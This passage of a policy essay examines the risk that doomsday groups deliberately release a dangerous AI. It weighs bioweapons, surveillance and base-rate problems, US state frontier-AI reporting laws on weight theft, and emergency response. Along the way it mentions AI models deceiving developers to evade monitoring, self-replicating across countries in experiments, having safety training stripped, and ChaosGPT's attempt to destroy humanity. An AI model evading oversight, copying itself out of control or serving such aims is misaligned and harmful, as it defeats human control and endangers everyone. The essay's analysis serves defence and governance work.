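People who want a catastrophe might prefer to make a pathogen with an AI's advice rather than release an AI. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, biological weapons are the only existing weapons with which terrorists could plausibly threaten human survival on their own. A contagious disease spreads without further help and, unlike an AI, has no goals that could change.

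Timing may also make a deliberate release less likely. An AI that could end civilisation by itself would have to plan an attack, carry it out and overcome resistance. An AI that could help a person do the same would need only some of these abilities. Dangerous advice should therefore become available first, and an impatient group would use it rather than wait. If so, releasing an AI might never be anyone's best option.

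Experts disagree about how soon anyone could make such a disease. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that genetic engineering requires less and less skill. Winning student teams in an international competition now do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years earlier. Some experts still see persistent technical obstacles, especially for small groups, and point out that biologists have much to learn about how genes interact. In one study, the US National Academies described several bottlenecks but judged that scientists could overcome most or all of them in time. The attackers would then have to produce the disease, spread it and defeat quarantines and vaccines.

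AI has made the written part of developing a biological weapon easier for beginners, but Aum's experience suggests that many would still fail in the laboratory. A programmer with no laboratory training might find it easier to release an AI. The choice of weapon also depends on the person's goal. The Gaia Liberation Front favoured viruses because it wanted other species to live. People who worship an AI, or think one should inherit the world, would gain nothing from a disease, because their aim is to free the AI.

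Substituting another weapon for AI lowers the risk of a release, but it lowers the risk of a catastrophe by less, or not at all. If four out of five people who would have released an AI make a pathogen instead, each capable actor's yearly chance of releasing an AI falls from one in a million to one in five million. With a million capable actors, the yearly chance of a catastrophic release then falls from 63 percent to 18 percent. Whether the world is safer depends on how often the pathogens cause a catastrophe. Stricter control of laboratories might also lead some people who would have made a pathogen to try an AI instead.

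The two methods can also overlap. An AI whose owners told it to kill as many people as possible might decide that a disease was the best way to do it, so good defences against disease would reduce the danger from both methods.

### Agents of Doom

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks attention to murderous individuals misses the main source of danger. In a 2021 BBC article, he argued that a few powerful institutions, which he calls "Agents of Doom", create most catastrophic risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he worked, quotes on its website his view that the common source of nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies is "secretive, unchecked, power". In *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, in the Burlington Gazette, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and includes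 AI among the dangers they produce. He rejects the idea that humanity as a whole is to blame.

FJehn concludes that terrorists pose a far smaller threat than the leaders of major states and companies. The United States and Russia own almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. About 100 producers account for the vast majority of carbon dioxide emissions, and only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful AIs. These institutions don't want a catastrophe, but they profit from dangerous activities while everyone shares the risk, and competition discourages any one of them from stopping.

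Kemp is right about who has the means today. The people most eager to end the world have usually been poor, isolated or incompetent, while governments have had enough nuclear weapons to devastate it for decades. His argument also suggests that an accident or a war involving a powerful AI is more likely than a release by a sect. In a study of malevolent leaders that FJehn also cites, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann add the case of a dictator with the temperament of a mass killer, who would have both the motive and a state's resources.

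But AI differs from Kemp's other examples, such as nuclear missiles, because a company that publishes a model's weights gives a copy to anyone who wants it. Training a powerful AI takes an enormous institution, but a single person can run one, so the few institutions that create the danger may not be the only ones able to use it.

Torres discusses Kemp's argument in the 2023 paper on omnicidal terrorists and proposes combining the two approaches, because getting safely through this century will require dealing with both problems. The approaches fit together well for deliberate release. In the formula, p depends partly on how many people want a catastrophe and how determined they are, which Torres has studied. N depends largely on how powerful companies and governments make their AIs, how well they guard them, and which ones they publish. Both matter because a sect can only release an AI that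 someone has built, and a company can't choose who downloads a dangerous AI once it has published it.

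## How can governments guard against such groups without punishing beliefs?

To stop a sect from releasing an AI, the police have to find it first. Searching by belief, the obvious method, would make suspects of many harmless people. Almost everyone who expects the world to end, thinks it wrong to have children or puts the biosphere before humanity will never hurt anyone, and in a free country people may express these beliefs openly. Governments need a way to notice the few who are preparing an attack without treating the rest as suspects.

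### Kallenborn and Ackerman's proposals

Kallenborn and Ackerman want states to assign somebody in their intelligence or police agencies to watch for terrorists who hope to destroy humanity. The job could go to a separate unit or to officers who already work on mass-casualty attacks. Real cases are so rare that a separate unit would probably have other work too, such as advising colleagues about apocalyptic cults. A cheaper option is to train specialists in several agencies and bring them together when a threat appears, but then a senior official has to recognise the threat in time.

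The officers would watch terrorist groups that openly want to end the world, factions with that aim inside other terrorist groups, and organisations that hold active apocalyptic beliefs but have never attacked anyone. Watching peaceful organisations is the most troubling part. Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that it would be hard to do this without violating freedom of religion and speech, but they offer no solution. One starting point would be to let officers read what a group publishes, but require evidence of a crime before they infiltrate it or tap its phones.

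Kallenborn and Ackerman also want governments to monitor who can get hold of dangerous technology and expertise, as ordinary counterterrorism already does to some extent. Such monitoring is easier to reconcile with free speech because it applies to everyone who seeks the technology, whatever they believe.

They next propose protecting against the spoiler attacks they warn about, which target the measures that hold other dangers back. Protection matters most when a measure has no substitute or has to work at a particular moment. They suggest backups, such as extra seed banks, and a stronger security culture in civilian bodies like NASA that aren't used to thinking about attackers. The same advice suits AI companies, which could keep a second, independent way of shutting down a powerful model. Security can also get in the way of safety. Guards responding to a bomb threat at a data centre, for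 example, might lock out the only engineers able to repair its safeguards.

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that states have a moral obligation to help one another against such groups, even when they are adversaries. Between rivals, they expect this to mean little more than sharing intelligence about specific threats. Ackerman told Stone that neither Russia nor China has any interest in the world being destroyed, which gives them a reason to listen. Sharing would still be awkward with AI, because a government that warned a rival about a stolen model would also reveal that there was a copy to find, and the rival might want it.

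### Why a test for dangerous believers would mostly catch innocent people

Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people in a large country hold a strong form of one of these beliefs, and that ten of them are planning a catastrophe. The police have a program that scans online posts. It flags 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate for a test of human intentions.

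| | Planning a catastrophe | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| People the program flags | 9 | About 100,000 |
| People it doesn't flag | 1 | About 9,900,000 |

Someone the program flags has about a one in 11,000 chance of being a plotter. If clearing each person took an investigator two days, the police would need about 900 investigators for a year, and the nine plotters could carry on in the meantime.

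A second test of the same quality would cut the list to about 1,000 innocent people and eight plotters, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. They probably wouldn't, because both are likely to wrongly flag a lonely person who posts bleak jokes about extinction.

The result is very different if the police start from something people have done. Suppose they receive 1,000 reports of specific preparations, such as an attempt to bribe someone with access to model weights, and 20 of the reports are true. The same test would then flag 18 plotters and about ten innocent people. The test is no more accurate than before, but plotters are much more common among the people tested.

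A person's reading reveals little about whether they will turn violent. According to Baumgartner, the Palm Springs bomber left links to antinatalist forums, YouTube videos and a transcript of videos by the man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School. But many readers of antinatalist forums would never hurt anyone, and researchers read killers' writings as part of their work. Far fewer people send someone large quantities of a chemical used in explosives, as prosecutors say the bomber's friend did.

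People close to a group often see such preparations first, as RISE's recruits and Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours did. This gives governments a practical as well as a moral reason to leave peaceful believers alone. An efilist who hears a friend talk about killing is more likely to call the police if the police haven't been treating every efilist as a terrorist.

### Emergency powers

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways a response to terrorism could end in permanent repression. A government that is sincerely worried about security might build a system to watch everyone, and a later government might use it to crush opposition. Or people who already want absolute power might use an attack as an excuse to take it, as the Nazis did after the Reichstag fire of 1933.

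The threat of extinction makes both more likely, because it can seem to justify anything. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that the United States defended torture, violations of civil liberties and the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan as ways to prevent another September 11. They ask what a state might do if it believed humanity's survival was at stake.

Estimates of expected deaths can make extreme measures seem reasonable. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which would not justify mass arrests. But an official who also counts trillions of people who might live in the future can make the figure as large as they like. The calculation is misleading unless it also includes the chance that the emergency measures will themselves cause a catastrophe, as in Kallenborn and Ackerman's example of a superintelligence sent after terrorists.

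A state could also use the threat as a pretext for persecution without believing in it. Antinatalists, deep ecologists and small religious sects would be convenient targets because they are unpopular and have already published their views.

Repression might create the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković would rather fight totalitarian movements and help people leave them than expand surveillance. He would also map future technologies so that governments could steer research away from the most dangerous ones.

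The hypothesis is reasonable, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Even in the novel, the astrophysicist's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity through radical ecology. Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the Palm Springs bomber all came from democracies. Aum supports the hypothesis in one respect, because Asahara ran it much like a small totalitarian state.

### Should governments watch everyone?

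Bostrom gives the best-known argument for much stronger policing. He argues that if a weapon as simple as his "easy nukes" became possible, recalling the materials would take too long, and censorship could only delay the spread of the method. Harsh punishment would not deter the "apocalyptic residual", even if the police were certain to catch them all, so the state would have to see them preparing and stop them in time.

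To show what this might take, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. AI checks the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global income.

Such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", where a future tyrant would only have to switch the system on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce that risk. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

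Bostrom says that the danger of such inventions is one reason for governments to use surveillance, but he doesn't conclude that they should. He says there are also serious reasons against it, and that his paper doesn't weigh them all. For example, he mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual.

Critics question how great the danger is. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing without limits. According to a summary of his post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The small number of people who want a catastrophe is limited reassurance, because a few would be enough if the weapon were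 powerful and easy to use.

Surveillance is also poorly suited to preventing the release of an AI. Bostrom says surveillance works only if officers can tell dangerous acts from ones that nobody wants to forbid. A camera may show something alarming when someone mixes chemicals, but someone retraining a model for a massacre looks the same as a student or a safety researcher. Officers would have to read and understand what was on every programmer's screen.

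A network that tracked every person on Earth would itself be dangerous, because an AI that gained access to it could find the last survivors of a catastrophe much more easily.

Narrower measures would avoid much of this. For biotechnology, Bostrom recommends tracking key equipment, checking customers and laboratory staff, and making it easier for employees to report problems. Governments could apply similar checks to people who handle the most capable AI models without watching anyone else.

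### What AI laws require when somebody steals a model

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, which they call frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three laws follow the same template. The laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| Law | In force from | Usual deadline for a report | Who receives it |
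|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |

California counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same condition in New York's amended law. If a doomsday group stole a model and spent six months preparing to release it, neither law would require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured or killed. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but fear of embarrassment might discourage it.

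New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it made theft, malicious use or escape of the weights reportable if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That was a much better rule for this threat because it would have given the state time to act before anyone died.

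The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the Senate passed, is oddly stricter about reporting a model's deception than its theft. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. If someone steals a copy of the same model, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it causes an injury. The rule requiring a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger doesn't clearly close this gap, because it applies to critical safety incidents and the theft isn't one until it causes an injury.

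The laws do more to prevent theft. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Illinois also requires independent audits. Neither requirement helps once a developer has published the weights.

The Illinois text calls for developers to assess the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades control. A deliberate release fits the crime or cyberattack category well, but it fits the evasion category poorly because the person using the AI would want it to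 be out of control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would not cover a lawful federal decision to release an AI against terrorists.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models against theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies should report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

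### When the person responsible is not a developer

All these duties fall on the companies that make AI. The Illinois text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model, or starts training one, using more than 10^26 calculations. That doesn't cover a sect that downloads a finished model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training, and stripping out safety training takes far less. Even if the duties did apply to a sect planning a massacre, it would be unlikely to file the required reports.

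The original developer might still learn what had happened and tell the authorities. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul addressed incident reports about modified models. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), a company making a report can distinguish what it controlled from what other people did. That should encourage companies to report, since they wouldn't be accepting blame for someone else's crime.

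Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a New York system through which members of the public can also report incidents, and California and Illinois have similar ones. A former sect member could use New York's, but if they only suspected that the group was planning a release, they would do better to call the police.

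The police would rely on ordinary criminal law. Theft, hacking and conspiracy to murder are already crimes, and prosecutors did not need an AI law to charge the Palm Springs bomber's alleged supplier. But downloading and retraining an open-weight model is usually legal, so a careful person working alone might commit no obvious crime until the day of the release.

Legislators could make it an offence to prepare such a release, as Britain has done for terrorist acts, so that the police could step in earlier. To avoid punishing beliefs, courts would have to require proof of both a practical step and an intention to cause a catastrophe, and an essay in favour of extinction would prove neither.

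### Responding after a release

California and Illinois send reports of AI incidents to agencies that are used to fires and floods, which stay in one region and leave visible damage. A released AI might spread across regions without leaving visible damage. Even at the slowest copying speed in Air and colleagues' tests, an AI could make 72 copies, one after another, before a 72-hour reporting deadline and 360 before California's 15-day deadline.

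A company's first incident report in Illinois needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a short description, which is sensible because the company can write it quickly. But emergency workers would also need to know what the model can do, which computers can run it, and how to recognise a copy. A government could ask developers to prepare this information in advance for every powerful model and keep it secure until someone needs it.

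A response plan would also have to settle who may order a cloud company to shut down its customers' machines. Waiting for a court order might delay the response by a day, but an immediate shutdown might cut off a hospital. Rules written beforehand could allow short shutdowns on weak evidence and require a judge's approval to extend them. An automatic time limit would also make it harder for the government to keep its emergency powers after the emergency ends.

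No government could do this alone, since the chain of copies in Air and colleagues' experiment passed through four countries in less than three hours. The Illinois text allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign ones. Countries would need to agree in advance whom to call and whether they would disconnect computers at a rival's request. An inexpensive exercise could test this by giving officials in two countries a fictional report on a Friday evening and timing how long they took to reach each other.

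### Is it safe to discuss this in public?

A warning about deliberate release could give someone the idea. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Just drawing attention to a subject can create this risk. *What are information hazards* explains that if a country talks constantly about defending itself against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are an especially promising weapon.

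Silence about such people also carries risks, because governments can hardly prepare for them if nobody may mention them. Torres objected to such silence in 2016 and returned to the problem in a 2018 paper, *Agential risks and information hazards*, and asked in its subtitle whether the topic is unavoidable but dangerous. According to FJehn, Torres called that year for more concern about people who express omnicidal beliefs as dangerous technologies become easier to obtain.

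Bostrom's paper on dangerous technologies illustrates the dilemma with the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. They had little reason to listen unless he explained why, but explaining spread the dangerous idea further.

Secrets are also hard to keep when many people can reveal them. Suppose 20 researchers know a dangerous detail, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing it because they think the world would be better off knowing. The chance that at least one publishes it is 64 percent, even though nearly all of them would rather keep it secret.

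The general idea of using AI to destroy humanity is no longer worth hiding. For decades, films have shown machines destroying humanity, and in 2023 ChaosGPT's user posted online his attempt to make an AI do it. Classifying the whole subject would also keep voters from objecting when a government exaggerates the threat to justify new powers.

Pistono and Yampolskiy decided to withhold details that could help an attacker, which is a good rule for everyone else. The public can judge a proposed law without knowing how to get past a particular company's safeguards. A researcher who discovers a way past them should tell the company privately and give it time to fix the problem. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so the researcher may have to keep the details private for good.
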